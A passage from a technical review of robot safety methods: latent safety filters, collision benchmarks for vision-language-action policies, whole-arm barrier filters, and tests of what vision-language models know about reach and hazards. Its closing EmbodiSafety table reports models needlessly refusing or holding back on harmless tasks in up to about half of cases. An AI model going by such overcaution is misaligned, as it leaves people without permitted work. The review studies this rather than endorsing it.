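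The filter treats any predicted step with u above a limit as a failure, just like a spill. The reachability calculation then steers the robot away from states that would force it into unfamiliar situations. Seo and colleagues set the limit using recordings they had kept out of training. Each recording gets a score near the top of its range of disagreement. With 99 recordings and a tolerance of 5% false alarms, the limit is the 95th smallest score. This procedure limits how often the filter treats familiar situations as unfamiliar, but it doesn't limit how many real dangers the filter misses. When they raised the limit by 0.3, the share of unsafe states the filter recognised fell from 95% to 43%.

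They then simulated an arm that had to pull the middle block out of a stack of three and leave the top block resting on the bottom one. Each filter faced 1,000 random starting positions:

| Filter | Succeeded | Failed | Ran out of time | Actions replaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58% | 41% | 1% | 0% |
| Latent filter without an uncertainty check | 68% | 30% | 1% | 7% |
| With disagreement (u) | 72% | 20% | 8% | 38% |
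| With total uncertainty, including ordinary randomness | 54% | 18% | 28% | 51% |

The disagreement check prevented a third of the failures that remained with the simpler filter, but it replaced five times as many actions and left more attempts unfinished. Using total uncertainty prevented slightly more failures but had much greater drawbacks. Seo and colleagues also tested a real robot arm playing Jenga by replaying 50 movements that had toppled the tower. The tower fell less often with the uncertainty-aware filter than with the simpler one.

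A failure rate of 20% is still far too high for a robot near people. The predictors can also give the same wrong answer, even in familiar situations. And the method assumes that the robot starts in a familiar, safe state and that no unknown disturbance appears while it works. A worker who walks into the aisle can violate that assumption.

### Changing what counts as harm

The filters described so far learn one kind of failure in training, but an area of a table may be free in the morning and hold someone's laptop in the afternoon. *AnySafe* (Agrawal, Seo and colleagues, 2025) lets a user specify a failure with a picture. The filter compares the latent state of that picture with the states it predicts, and intervenes before they become too similar. During training, any recorded image can serve as the picture to avoid.

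In the simulated car test, a filter that used the world model's own measure of similarity classed 48% of unsafe states as safe. Agrawal and colleagues added a small network trained to pick out the differences that matter, in this case the car's position, and the figure fell to 8.2%. A filter built for one fixed obstacle, using a yes-or-no classifier, misclassed 4.1%. The extra errors seem to come from using similarity instead of a classifier, because a similarity-based filter for one fixed obstacle misclassed 8.0%.

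They also tested a real robot arm that swept chocolates across a table. After training on 1,300 recordings, AnySafe recognised a forbidden area that lay between two others. Three separate fixed filters all missed it. But AnySafe works only with pictures of situations in the world model's training data, so a user can't protect a hand by showing the filter a picture of one if the training data contained no hands.

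### Cameras, lidar and a walking robot

Li's master's thesis, *Latent Safety Filtering for Humanoid Locomotion* (2026), compared sensors for a Unitree G1 humanoid walking past plastic bins. A safety filter replaced unsafe commands for the robot's walking speed and turning, and left the joints to an existing controller. Li tested a camera, lidar and both together, first with a value function that judged the present state and proposed command directly, then with a world model that predicted one step ahead. The real-robot figures below come from ten set-ups with a bin near the robot's path, after further training on 157 recordings from the robot.

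| Sensors | Collisions in simulation | The same with a world model | Collisions in 10 real runs | The same with a world model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 49% | – | 10 | – |
| Camera | 30% | 27% | 5 | 4 |
| Lidar | 20% | 23% | 1 | 1 |
| Both | 18% | 19% | 1 | 1 |

The choice of sensor mattered much more than the world model. Before the further training, the camera filter hit the bin in 8 of 10 real runs, so what it had learned from simulated images transferred poorly. Lidar measures distance directly, and its filter hit the bin in only 3. With any combination of sensors, the world model changed the result in at most one real run in ten. This doesn't show that prediction is useless, because the value function already estimates long-term safety, one step is only about a fifteenth of a second, and the bins stood still.

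Even the best filters let the robot get closer than intended. Training counted coming within 1 metre of an obstacle as a failure, but with both sensors and no world model, the real robot came within 0.68 metres of the bin's centre on average. The thesis's simulation figures also need some caution. Without a filter, the robot had a collision rate of 49% and a success rate of 55%, which add up to more than 100% even though a run with a collision can't count as a success.

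### How well world models predict contact

To predict an injury, a model has to get the time, place and force of a contact right. Researchers have begun to measure these separately. In *TouchWorld* (2026), a model that predicts readings from touch sensors was right about the timing of contact 86.3% of the time, but the predicted and actual contact areas overlapped by only 52.7% (shared area divided by combined area). This matters for safety because a model that predicts twice the true contact area will underestimate the pressure by half, even if it gets the force right.

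*Amortizing Object-Trajectory Tracking with a Differentiable Contact World Model* (2026) describes a model with contact built into its structure. Its error in impulse, the force of a contact added up over time, was 13.3%. Its position error was 1.06 centimetres after 8 predicted steps and 3.32 centimetres after 32, compared with 1.97 and 8.15 for a plain network. Building in some physics therefore helps, especially over longer predictions. A 3-centimetre error can still make a gripper close on the fingers holding a cup instead of on the cup, though these errors may be acceptable for plugging in a cable.

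*ContactGuard* (2026) uses prediction to decide whether to go ahead with a grasp. Just before a two-armed robot closes its gripper, a world model predicts the latent state that will follow, and a small classifier uses that prediction to estimate the chance of failure. If the chance is too high, the robot abandons the grasp. The failures are missed grasps, slips and disturbed objects, not injuries.

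The most worrying error is to predict that an action will go well when it won't. *PlayWorld* (2026) tested video models on more than 500 clips of robots handling objects, including missed grasps, slips and collisions. The most common failure of the comparison models was "hallucinated success", in which the predicted video shows the robot succeeding when it actually failed. *PlayWorld* instead trains its model on a robot's unsupervised play, which covers a wider range of outcomes. The test scored predictions by how closely they resembled the real images, so a video could score well and still misplace a small but harmful contact.

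*World Models for Robotic Manipulation* (2026), a survey, concludes that current benchmarks do not specify contact, force or recovery from failure well enough, and calls for direct tests of hallucination. According to *stable-worldmodel* (2026), standard tests also often stay close to the training conditions. A model can then do well by exploiting coincidences in its data, without learning how things move. In *stable-worldmodel-v1*, Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues (2026) built test environments where experimenters can change a scene's appearance and physical properties separately, and used them to study DINO-WM. The Skittles filter, which uses this type of world model, coped with a bag of a new colour but not with a stiffer one.

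## How often learned controllers collide, and what safety filters add

Most standard tests check only where the object ends up, so a robot that knocks over a glass while putting a cup in the right place would still pass. Several groups have recently rerun such tests and counted the contacts along the way.

### Safety violations in successful runs

Fan, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *SafeVLA-Bench*, recorded forces and movements while VLAs performed two existing sets of simulated tasks, LIBERO (an arm moving objects on a tabletop) and RoboCasa-365 (an arm working in a kitchen). They tested 24 policies, three of them on both sets. Fifteen of the 18 tabletop policies completed more than 90% of their tasks, but each of the fifteen broke at least one safety rule in 18% to 28% of its runs. In the kitchen, each policy broke at least one rule in 38% to 56% of its successful runs.

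A run counts as unsafe if any of the following happens, however briefly:

- A contact force exceeds 200 newtons. Three of the eight rules concern force, one for the arm against furniture, one for a held object against furniture and one for all contacts.
- An object that has nothing to do with the task moves by more than 5 millimetres.
- A held object tilts by more than 15 degrees while the robot carries it, or slips down more than 2 centimetres in the grip.
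- The torque at a joint exceeds 87 newton-metres, or the arm touches itself.

Each rule applies only where it makes sense, so a robot may tilt a bottle that it has to slide into a wine rack, for example. Excessive force was the most common violation overall, occurring in 12% of tabletop runs and 40% of kitchen runs. No policy exceeded the torque limit.

A yes-or-no count treats a contact of 201 newtons the same as one of 500, so Fan and colleagues also measured how deep each violation went:

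depth = min(1, excess over the limit / (severe value − limit))

The severe value for force is set at 400 newtons, so a contact of 201 newtons has a depth of 0.005, one of 300 has 0.5, and one of 400 or more has 1. Averaging the worst depth from each run can change which policy looks safest. In the kitchen, the policy π0 had the fewest unsafe successes, partly because it rarely succeeded, but it had the deepest violations.

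The rates depend heavily on the force limit. On average, 71% of successful kitchen runs broke a rule with the limit at 100 newtons, 46% at 200, and 26% at 500. Most of the excessive forces were brief, typically lasting one control step (0.05 seconds) on the tabletop and four in the kitchen. When Fan and colleagues ignored those that lasted one step, 26% to 46% of successful kitchen runs were still unsafe.

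The limit comes from ISO/TS 15066, but a robot that stays below it could still press too hard on a person's face or hand, for which the specification sets lower clamping limits. The simulated scenes contained no people, and the simulator computes contact once per time step, which blurs short impacts and makes their size partly an artefact. Fan and colleagues also ran a small trial on a real arm. They judged two of the rules from video and found 4 of 26 successful runs unsafe.

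Some of the violations may be due to the task. Every successful run that involved moving an object from a drawer to the counter broke a rule, regardless of the policy. Either the task can hardly be done without hard contact, or the rule is too strict for it.

### Are more capable policies safer?

The kitchen results give little support for the idea that collisions come only from a lack of skill and would disappear as policies improve. Among five policies tested from the same starting conditions, the success rate ranged from 43% to 82%, but the share of runs without a violation stayed between 49% and 52%. When two policies were compared on the same set of tasks, the more successful one was also the safer one only about two-thirds of the time.

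Lyu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *ForesightSafety-VLA*, found a much stronger connection. They added hazards such as hot pans, fragile objects and narrow gaps to 66 simulated scenarios and sorted every run into one of four outcomes:

| Policy | Safe success | Unsafe success | Safe failure | Unsafe failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA-oft | 42% | 6% | 37% | 15% |
| RDT | 30% | 10% | 34% | 26% |
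| DP | 24% | 10% | 34% | 32% |
| ACT | 20% | 12% | 31% | 37% |

When weaker policies failed, a larger share of their failures were unsafe, rather than harmless ones such as stopping or never reaching the object. For ACT, the weakest policy, 54% of failures were unsafe, compared with 29% for OpenVLA-oft, the strongest.

Lyu and colleagues compute a margin for each hazard, such as the allowed force minus the measured force. A negative margin is a violation, and a small positive one is a warning that adds to a running penalty. The warnings reveal risks that a count of violations misses. In one run, a robot lifted a pot successfully but spent 62% of the time too close to at least one hazard. Changes to the layout or the camera images reduced safety much more than rewording the instruction did, unless the new instruction was ambiguous or malicious.

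Differences between the two studies could explain the disagreement. Lyu and colleagues compared four very different policies, including two that are not VLAs in the usual sense, and many of their hazards were things to avoid. Kitchen tasks involve a lot of contact with furniture, and ordinary training doesn't encourage gentle contact. Better perception wouldn't teach a robot how hard to push a drawer, though it would help it avoid a hot pan.

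In *LIBERO-Safety*, Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2026) use a stricter count. They end a run as soon as the robot touches a forbidden object or grips a delicate one too hard, so a run can succeed only if it is safe. They trained eight VLAs on 19,664 collision-free demonstrations, then tested them on tasks that included reaching around a simulated human hand holding an object. In runs with unfamiliar hands and objects, the best model, π0.5, succeeded 51% of the time and collided 10% of the time. The other 39% of runs failed without a collision, for example because the robot hesitated until time ran out or picked up the wrong object.

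These collision rates are low by the standards of this field, but a robot that stalls has fewer chances to hit anything. A conventional motion planner with complete knowledge of the scene succeeded in 87% of the same tasks and never collided, so most of them could be done safely. Training π0.5 on 500 demonstrations per task instead of 50 cut its collisions only from 12.7% to 10.0%. Cui and colleagues acknowledge that their simulation can't fully capture real contact, hardware delays or unpredictable people.

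### Contact during navigation

Robots that follow spoken or written directions through a building have a similar problem. Pham, Luong and Le (2026), in *Successful but Unsafe*, tested six published navigation agents on 1,839 routes in simulated homes. Depending on the agent, 38.5% to 56.8% of successful runs included contact with a wall or furniture. The agent that reached its goal most often also had the highest percentage of successful runs with contact.

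In the simulator's usual setting, an agent that walks into a sofa slides along it and continues, which masks the consequences of collisions. When Pham and colleagues turned sliding off, so that a blocked agent stayed where it was, success rates fell by 12 to 36 percentage points. Some earlier software detected collisions by checking whether the agent had stopped moving. With sliding on, this check missed the collision in 78% to 88% of the runs that had one.

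Here a contact means only that the simulator shortened a step that would have taken the robot outside the walkable area. The simulator doesn't model the force of a contact, so brushing a curtain counts the same as running into a glass cabinet, and nothing in the scene moves.

Pham and colleagues then looked for signals that could predict a collision within the next three actions. They scored each signal by how often it ranked a moment that preceded a collision as riskier than a safe moment, where 0.5 is chance. The agents' ratings of their own possible actions scored at most 0.67, and some scored below 0.5. Distances from a depth camera scored 0.76 to 0.83. A record of places where the agent had already been blocked scored 0.86 to 0.98, because agents kept walking into the same obstacle.

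They used the last two signals to build a guard that needs no training. It blocks a forward step that would leave the agent's body within 5 centimetres of a visible surface or that has failed before, and then turns the agent towards a clear direction. With sliding off, the guard removed 62% to 98% of the collision steps and raised success rates by 7 to 29 percentage points. With sliding on, success rates hardly changed, but more of the successful runs were free of contact.

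The guard's record of blocked steps and its depth check improve different outcomes. For one agent, the record alone raised the success rate from 50.5% to 57.6% but left the share of runs that succeeded without contact at 29.1%. The depth check alone raised that share to 39.2%. The record requires no description of the robot's body, but it can only prevent repeat collisions. Preventing a first collision requires information about how much space the body takes up.

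### A filter for the whole arm

An arm is harder to protect than a navigation agent, which the simulator treats as an upright cylinder. The SafeLIBERO benchmark adds obstacles to the LIBERO tasks, either close to the target object or in the path along which the robot carries it. Wilkinson and colleagues used SafeLIBERO to test VLPSA, their safety filter for VLAs.

VLPSA needs a function h that is positive in free space and zero on the surface of every obstacle. The software divides the workspace into small cells, marks the occupied ones and solves Poisson's equation in the space between them:

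∂²h/∂x² + ∂²h/∂y² + ∂²h/∂z² = f

where f is negative everywhere. In one dimension, with two walls a metre apart and f = −2, the solution is h = x(1 − x), where x is the distance from the first wall. The filter then applies the barrier-function condition described earlier, under which h may shrink only in proportion to its size. With γ at 2 per second, a point 30 centimetres from the wall may approach it at 1.05 metres per second, and one 10 centimetres away at about 0.23.

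The filter applies this limit to hundreds of points across the arm's surface. It uses forward kinematics to compute where each point is and how each joint moves it. To cover the gaps between points, it enlarges every obstacle by the spacing of the points. It then chooses the joint speeds that best follow the policy's intended path while keeping every point within its limit.

When the robot picks up an object, its software adds the object to the robot's explicit self-model, so an engineer doesn't have to enter a new length. Once the gripper closes, the software takes a box around the object from an image detector, enlarges it by the furthest the object could shift in the grip, and trims away parts that the sensors show to be empty. It then covers what is left with more points, which move with the hand.

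The results cover 1,600 runs per method, all with stationary obstacles. VLSA, an earlier filter, protects only the hand, and only from the obstacle most likely to be in the way.

| Method | Avoided collisions | Completed the task | Did both |
|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 without a filter | 23.1% | 49.1% | 18.3% |
| VLSA | 73.0% | 68.1% | 54.4% |
| VLPSA without points for held objects | 76.7% | 52.2% | 38.0% |
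| VLPSA | 91.2% | 55.5% | 52.1% |

The points for held objects cut the collision rate from 23.3% to 8.8%. Without them, the whole-arm filter was hardly better at avoiding collisions than the hand-only one. This is partly because the benchmark places most of its obstacles in the way of the hand and whatever it is carrying.

Filtering did not lower the success rate overall, because a collision often makes the task fail anyway. But VLPSA completed fewer tasks than VLSA, and on tasks that vary the target object, VLPSA completed fewer than the unfiltered policy (39% versus 49.5%). Sometimes the filter blocked the policy from touching the object it was reaching for. In other cases the robot needed a long detour, but π0.5 kept outputting the direct route.

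On a real Franka arm, the complete calculation has to be fast enough for moving obstacles. Calculating over the whole workspace on a grid of 1-centimetre cells took 262 milliseconds, long enough for a person's hand moving at 1.6 metres per second to travel 42 centimetres. Wilkinson and colleagues cut this to 8.5 milliseconds by combining a coarse grid over the whole workspace with a fine one around the task. In a demonstration, the arm twice put a banana in a bowl while a person and a ball kept getting in its way, and h stayed positive throughout. They did not report how often such attempts fail.

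The sample points also keep the arm from trying to avoid itself. The software discards any sensor reading close to one of them, with an extra margin of 2 centimetres for errors. A finger inside that margin could be deleted from the map along with the arm. Wilkinson and colleagues assume that nothing starts inside the margin and that the safety filter keeps the robot far enough away afterwards.

The guarantee for a held object requires accurate motors and cautious estimates of obstacles. The object must also stay fixed in the grip and inside its box, and the box must be clear of obstacles at the start. An object resting on a table fails the last condition, so the filter can only move it towards safety. Some of the remaining collisions happened because the cameras never captured the obstacle or the object slipped. Others happened because the simulator's simplified shapes stick out beyond the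 visible ones, so the arm could touch an invisible edge and be knocked off course. The arm may also be unable to move away from very fast obstacles in time.

### A filter that reads the policy's attention

A filter that treats everything as an obstacle would stop the robot from ever picking anything up. VLPSA identifies the target from the task description and removes it from the map. Other filters use a vision-language model to identify the target, which is slow enough that they typically do it only once, at the start. In *Your Model Already Knows*, Park, Zhang and colleagues (2026) present KNOWS, a filter that identifies the target faster by using one of the VLA policy's attention heads, small components that give more weight to some parts of the image than to others.

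To identify the target object, KNOWS uses the attention head in π0.5 that, across four recorded runs, attended most strongly to the object the robot was about to use. During a run, KNOWS adds up the attention each object has received over the last few images and divides it by the area the object covers to get a density. If a cup covers 3% of the image and receives 30% of the attention, while a box covers 10% and receives 40%, the cup's density is 10 and the box's is 4, so the cup is the target. KNOWS treats every other object as an obstacle, and if no object has a clear lead, it treats them all as obstacles.

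KNOWS represents each object and the robot's hand as ellipsoids, and a barrier filter keeps the hand's ellipsoid away from the others. Park and colleagues compared it with a filter that gets the correct obstacle from the simulator at the start of each run but never updates its position. They also added moving obstacles to SafeLIBERO, which cross the scene in a straight line for 1.5 seconds and then stop. Averaged over the four groups of tasks, the results were:

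| Obstacles | Method | Collided | Completed the task | Completed it without a collision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stationary | No filter | 82% | 56% | 16% |
| Stationary | Filter that looks once | 21% | 70% | 59% |
| Stationary | KNOWS | 27% | 69% | 57% |
| Moving | No filter | 76% | 69% | 21% |
| Moving | Filter that looks once | 71% | 64% | 26% |
| Moving | KNOWS | 27% | 69% | 56% |

The filter that locates obstacles only once is almost useless against moving ones, because it steers around where they used to be. KNOWS works about as well against moving obstacles as against stationary ones. On average it lowers task success only slightly, though it completed fewer of the long tasks than the unfiltered policy. These rates are not directly comparable with those for VLPSA, because Wilkinson and colleagues discarded contacts in which the visible surfaces never met.

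Reading the attention takes 0.8 milliseconds, since the policy has already computed most of it. The whole filter takes 49 milliseconds, mostly for finding and tracking objects. This just fits within the 50 milliseconds between the robot's commands. The moving obstacles were deliberately slower than the arm. KNOWS also fits its ellipsoids only at the start of a run, so it would presumably not protect a hand that reaches in later.

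The two filters take different things from the policy, but neither gets the robot's shape from it:

| | VLPSA | KNOWS |
|---|---|---|
| Taken from the policy | The intended path of the hand | The next movement of the hand, and the target |
| Supplied description of the body | The arm's joints and links, with points over its surface | An ellipsoid around the hand |
| Added while working | Points around a held object | Nothing |
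| Parts protected | The whole arm and what it holds | The hand |

Park and colleagues report occasional collisions with the elbow and upper arm, which KNOWS doesn't model. Extending KNOWS to cover them would not be simple, because π0.5 commands only the hand in these tests and a separate controller determines how the rest of the arm follows. Park and colleagues also simplified the test for whether two ellipsoids overlap, and they call the result a practical margin, not a formal certificate.

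So a VLA can contain usable information about what it is reaching for. This is some evidence that a learned controller already has much of what safety requires, but the information is about the scene, not the robot's body. Nobody in these studies tried to read the position of the elbow or the length of a held object from the policy's attention.

### Training the controller to avoid collisions

Filters can also make a task fail by pushing the robot off the policy's path. *VLA-Stem* (Zou, Yu and colleagues, 2026) examined runs in which a barrier filter prevented a collision but the task still failed. Small corrections near an object often ruined the grasp, and large detours took the arm into positions from which the VLA couldn't recover. The filter's collision rate with moving obstacles was low partly because some robots failed before they encountered the obstacle.

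Zou and colleagues instead put a small second policy between the VLA and the arm. It receives the path the VLA intends, the joint angles, the position of the hand, and the centre and size of each obstacle. They left the VLA unchanged and trained the second policy with reinforcement learning, first without obstacles, then with stationary ones and finally with moving ones. They rewarded it for completing the task and staying near the intended path, and penalised it for collisions. They did not penalise it for falling behind schedule, so it learned to wait for an obstacle to pass.

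Averaged over three simulated tasks, each with stationary and with moving obstacles, the results were:

| Method | Completed without a collision | Collided |
|---|---|---|
| π0.5 alone | 6% | 74% |
| π0.5 with further training on avoidance | 17% | 46% |
| Barrier filter for the hand | 24% | 29% |
| VLA-Stem | 53% | 21% |

Training the VLA itself on examples of avoidance helped a lot in some tasks, but when the robot had to stack cubes among stationary obstacles, success fell from 17% to under 1%. The VLA seemed to lose some of its grasping skill. When Zou and colleagues trained the second policy without the VLA's path, it collided in only 2% of runs with moving obstacles but never completed the task, which is a good reason to judge safety methods by task success as well as collisions.

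On a real arm, with 15 trials for each task and type of obstacle, VLA-Stem cut the collision rate from 73–100% to 20–40%. It got the obstacles' positions from printed markers on them, so these trials did not test whether it could find obstacles without markers.

Fan and colleagues tried a lighter form of training. They collected pairs of successful runs that began the same way, one safe and one unsafe, and trained π0.5 to prefer the safe one. With 607 pairs, the share of safe runs on one set of tabletop tasks rose from 85.0% to 90.8%, while the success rate fell from 99.5% to 98.7%. π0.5 could not have learned this difference from ordinary success labels, because both runs in each pair had succeeded.

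SafeVLA, a separate project despite its similar name, was one of the first attempts to train VLAs for safety, according to Fan and colleagues. It uses constrained reinforcement learning, which in its usual form seeks the highest reward for which the expected cost of violations stays below a limit:

maximise E[total reward], subject to E[total cost] ≤ d

If each collision counts as 1 and the limit d on the average per run is 0.1, a policy that collides once in ten runs meets the constraint. A limit on the average is therefore much weaker than a barrier condition, which applies at every moment. The limit also holds only in situations like those in training, whereas an engineer can check a filter's assumptions about the arm separately from the policy.

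VLA-Stem offers no guarantee either. Its second policy learned an implicit self-model in a simulator that contained the arm, but it does not receive the size of a held object as an input. A designer could add a whole-arm filter after such a policy, and the filter should then need to make fewer corrections. None of these studies tested that combination, though the dodgeball experiments described earlier included a similar one in simulation.

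## What vision-language models know about reach and danger

Some safety filters depend on a vision-language model (VLM) to identify the object a robot is supposed to touch. Designers also use VLMs to plan a robot's tasks and watch for hazards. VLMs learn mostly from pictures and text made by and for people, and little of it shows how far a particular robot's arm can reach or what its elbow is about to hit.

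These models are improving quickly. *The Bitter Lesson Comes to Robotics* (2026) tested nine general-purpose models by having them directly control real robot arms in six tasks. The models could handle objects in various ways, but were not yet precise or efficient enough to finish the tasks within a practical number of actions. Their performance doubled about every 54 days between July and October 2026, so 2025 scores are a poor guide to what current models can do.

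### Reading reach from a picture

Zhou, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *PhysVLM*, gave a VLM an image that shows what its robot can reach. Software produces the image in four steps:

1. It fills in a reachability map by trying many joint angles, once per arm.
2. A depth camera measures the position of every visible surface, and the software converts these positions from the camera's coordinates to the robot's.
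3. The software looks up each point in the map.
4. It greys out the parts of the depth image that the hand can't reach.

The VLM doesn't need the arm's link lengths, and the same kind of image works for any arm. The map covers only positions, not orientations or obstacles.

Zhou and colleagues trained a small model, PhysVLM, to use these images. They then asked 1,300 questions about six arms, such as whether a certain object was within reach. Four arms were simulated, and PhysVLM had trained on the same four types. The other two were real and new to it. The table gives average scores out of 100:

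| Model and input | Simulated arms | Real arms |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, camera image only | 56 | 59 |
| GPT-4o with the reach image | 58 | 67 |
| PhysVLM with the reach image | 75 | 64 |
| PhysVLM with a plain depth image instead | 62 | 58 |
| PhysVLM with neither | 59 | 54 |

Over all six arms, PhysVLM scored 71 and GPT-4o scored 57. At least some of the questions have yes-or-no answers, so GPT-4o's score may be little better than guessing. PhysVLM's lead comes mostly from the arms it had trained on. On the real arms, GPT-4o did slightly better than PhysVLM when it was given the same reach image. A plain depth image helped PhysVLM much less than the reach image did, because it shows how far away the mug is but not how far the arm extends.

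Reach also affected planning. When some objects were too far away and the robot had to move closer first, PhysVLM's plans succeeded 48% of the time and GPT-4o's 36%. When everything was within reach, GPT-4o did better, with 76% to PhysVLM's 69%.

*VRBench* (Chen, Shen and colleagues, 2026) gave newer models a harder test. Nine frontier VLMs received three views of a simulated kitchen, the arm's starting posture and an instruction. Each had to write out the entire movement as a list of hand poses, including when to open and close the gripper. Software then worked out the joint angles and checked whether the arm could follow the poses and whether it would hit anything. As with the policies that act directly, these checks revealed serious failures that checking only the task steps missed. In one plan for stacking bowls in a cabinet, part of the arm passed through a shelf.

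*World Action Agent* (2026) describes a similar weakness. VLMs are good at rough spatial judgements, but they struggle to give exact poses and to predict whether a robot can reach a pose without a collision. The paper's system therefore has the VLM rehearse each movement before the robot makes it.

VLMs do better when they receive the arm's reach as numbers. In *DemoFlow* (2026), a VLM received an overhead picture with a 10-centimetre grid, the positions of two arm bases and a short description of the arms' reach. It then estimated how far the objects in a demonstration could be moved or turned while keeping the task possible. Robots succeeded about as often with the VLM's ranges as with ranges from inverse kinematics. This suggests that VLMs can reason about reach but have trouble estimating it from ordinary images. *PhysV2A* (2026) avoids the problem by using a VLM only for constraints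 that depend on meaning and the robot's kinematics for reach.

### Actions for unfamiliar bodies

A cylindrical robot with a scoop can do different things with a cup than a person can. In *Assessing VLM-Driven Semantic-Affordance Inference for Non-Humanoid Robot Morphologies*, Jones, Hauert and Santos-Rodriguez (2026) described six robots to GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.1. Each robot was a cylinder 30 centimetres wide and 50 high that could do one thing: scoop, push, lift, cut, pick or collect. The models saw real and generated images of 100 kinds of object and had to list which ones each robot could act on.

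The score, called F1, combines correct answers (TP), false claims (FP) and misses (FN):

F1 = 2 TP / (2 TP + FP + FN)

A model that finds one in three of the possible actions and makes no false claims scores 2 / (2 + 0 + 2), or 0.5. Gemini had the best average across the six robots, also 0.5. For most of the robots, the models' errors were mainly possible actions they missed. The models did better with food and sports equipment than with construction materials, probably because their training images show people handling food and balls more often.

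Lifting and cutting were exceptions. The lifting robot could raise only things it could get underneath, but GPT-5 and Claude listed objects lying on the ground. The cutting robot could cut only paper, plastic and wood, but the models listed golf balls, screwdrivers and paint pots. Both limits were in the text, so the models failed to apply information they had been given. The lifting result is weak evidence, however, because the dataset contained only 11 examples of something that robot could lift, all of the same object.

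Some misses came from the test's design. When Jones and colleagues described a humanoid with the same capabilities as a person, the models often suggested throwing a ball or squeezing a toy. These answers were reasonable, but only pushing, picking and lifting counted in the scoring. The models gave such answers less often when given a precise description of an unusual body. In a preliminary trial, adding a simple description of the task raised scores by 0.03 to 0.1.

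Jones and colleagues consider the low rate of false claims good for safety. That is true when a robot uses the list to choose its next action, because a missed possibility only wastes an opportunity. It is not true when the robot uses the list to look for hazards, because a missed possibility may be a way to cause harm, such as pushing a vase off a table.

### Contact that is about to happen

A robot can hand a child a knife with exactly the same movement it would use for a spoon, so it needs to know what a knife is to recognize the danger. It also needs to measure distances to recognize that its elbow is about to hit a door. Researchers have mostly tested VLMs on these two kinds of danger separately.

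*Probing Collision Grounding in Vision-Language Models for Safe Human–Robot Collaboration* (Wang, Xu and Huang, 2026) tests the second kind with TouchSafeBench, a benchmark of 2,940 simulated episodes in which a four-legged robot with an arm follows a person through a home or moves objects near them. The simulator records every contact, so the correct answers don't depend on human judgment.

A VLM receives three moments from each clip and does one of two tasks. In the first, it decides whether the robot is moving safely, touching the scene (such as a wall or a sofa) or touching the person. In the second, it predicts whether the robot will hit the scene within a second or the person within about two-thirds of a second. The safe clips include near misses, in which the robot comes within 1.5 metres of the person without touching them.

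The table shows results with ordinary images from four cameras, including one on the robot's arm and one on the person's head. The first two columns show the average F1 score across the three possible answers, as a percentage, where guessing would score about 33.

| | Present state | Early warning | False alarms on near misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 56 | 48 | 74% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 51 | 49 | 70% |
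| Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6 | 46 | 41 | 34% |
| One human expert | 74 | 75 | 22% |

Gemini 3.1 Pro had the best early-warning score across all combinations of inputs, at 51. Gemini Robotics-ER, which has had extra training on spatial and physical reasoning for robots, raised far fewer false alarms but was no better at recognising collisions, so the absence of a warning from it does not indicate safety.

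The models were worst at detecting contact with the scene. Across models and inputs, they recognised 21% of collisions with the scene, which is below chance, compared with 39% of collisions with people. In about half the cases where they missed an approaching collision with the scene, they warned about the person instead. In one clip, a wall filled the view of the arm's camera, and the model reasoned that the robot's body could not be touching the wall because it was behind the camera. In other clips, the models seemed to call something a contact only if they could see damage or overlap.

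The task is hard for people too. With only the cameras on the arm and the person's head, the human expert scored about 58 and 60, and also did worst at detecting contact with the scene. Those cameras don't show the robot's whole body, and a light touch isn't visible.

Depth images didn't reliably improve the scores. An overhead map of the robot's and person's paths cut GPT-5.5's false alarms to 34%, but its score for the present state fell to 37. This is because a path on a map doesn't show whether two surfaces are touching.

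### Hazards that depend on meaning

To test what models know about injuries, Jindal, Kalashnikov and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI Perceive Physical Danger and Intervene?*, started from American emergency-room reports. In one, a three-year-old had put one of their grandmother's pills in their mouth. Their benchmark, ASIMOV-2.0, has three parts:

- 319 written scenarios, in which a model picks the likeliest injury and its severity, then judges how a proposed action would change the risk.
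- 287 generated videos of 5 to 10 seconds, in which it has to recognise a danger and give the last moment when a humanoid could have prevented the injury.
- 164 images with a written limit on the robot's body, such as a maximum load of 10 kilograms per arm, in which it has to point to objects the robot can safely handle.

GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.1, leading models in September 2025, identified the most likely injury in the written scenarios 92% of the time on average. Judging actions was harder, and the best model was right about the effect of a proposed action 74% of the time. Recognising risks in video was harder still. Accuracy was lower than in text by 27 percentage points for Claude and 40 for GPT-5.

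Gemini's estimate of the last moment to intervene was off by 0.75 seconds on average. In the earlier braking example, a robot travelling at 2 metres per second needed 0.35 seconds of warning, so an error that large could easily leave it too little time to stop.

The models also did poorly with bodily limits. Depending on the model, 39% to 75% of answers included at least one object that broke the stated limit. Gripper shape and type caused the most errors. For example, all three leading models chose unsafe places for a simple clamp to hold an object whose off-centre weight would make it swing round.

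Jindal and colleagues then trained a robotics model on 200 more examples that showed it how to list every object in the image, mark whether each met the limit, and only then answer. Reinforcement learning added a penalty for pointing at a forbidden object. The trained model broke the limits less often than any of the major models, and its written reasoning was half as long. Two hundred images are too few to teach much about weight or grip, so the training probably taught the model to use information it already had. But the training images came from the same process as the test images, so the gain may be smaller elsewhere.

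A robot must also notice hazards while it works. Lu, Chen and colleagues, in *IS-Bench*, put VLMs in charge of simulated household tasks with risks such as an oil bottle beside a burner. Even the best models completed fewer than 40% of the tasks safely. Instructions to think about safety first improved safety by 9.3% on average but lowered task success by 9.4%, a similar trade-off to the one in the tests by Sima and colleagues.

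### Choosing what to do about a hazard

Cui, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *EmbodiSafety*, tested what models do after they recognise a risk. A robot about to pass someone a knife can turn the blade away first, rather than simply obeying or refusing. Their 1,632 tasks therefore allow six responses: proceed, refuse, ask a question, proceed with precautions, recover from a failure, or call a human. Tasks with a single image allow the first four, and tasks with a sequence of two to eight images allow all six.

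An answer must pass three checks in order: choosing the right response, identifying the right risk and proposing a workable action. The last column below gives the share of harmless tasks in which the model did anything other than proceed.

| Model | Input | Right response | Right risk as well | Workable action as well | Held back needlessly |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Image | 73% | 70% | 56% | 49% |
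| Claude Opus 5.5 | Sequence | 72% | 67% | 62% | 42% |
| GPT-6 Astra | Image | 71% | 68% | 56% | 42% |
| GPT-6 Astra | Sequence | 73% | 66% | 57% | 26% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | Image | 46% | 42% | 37% | 2% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | Sequence | 37% | 20% | 13% | 47% |
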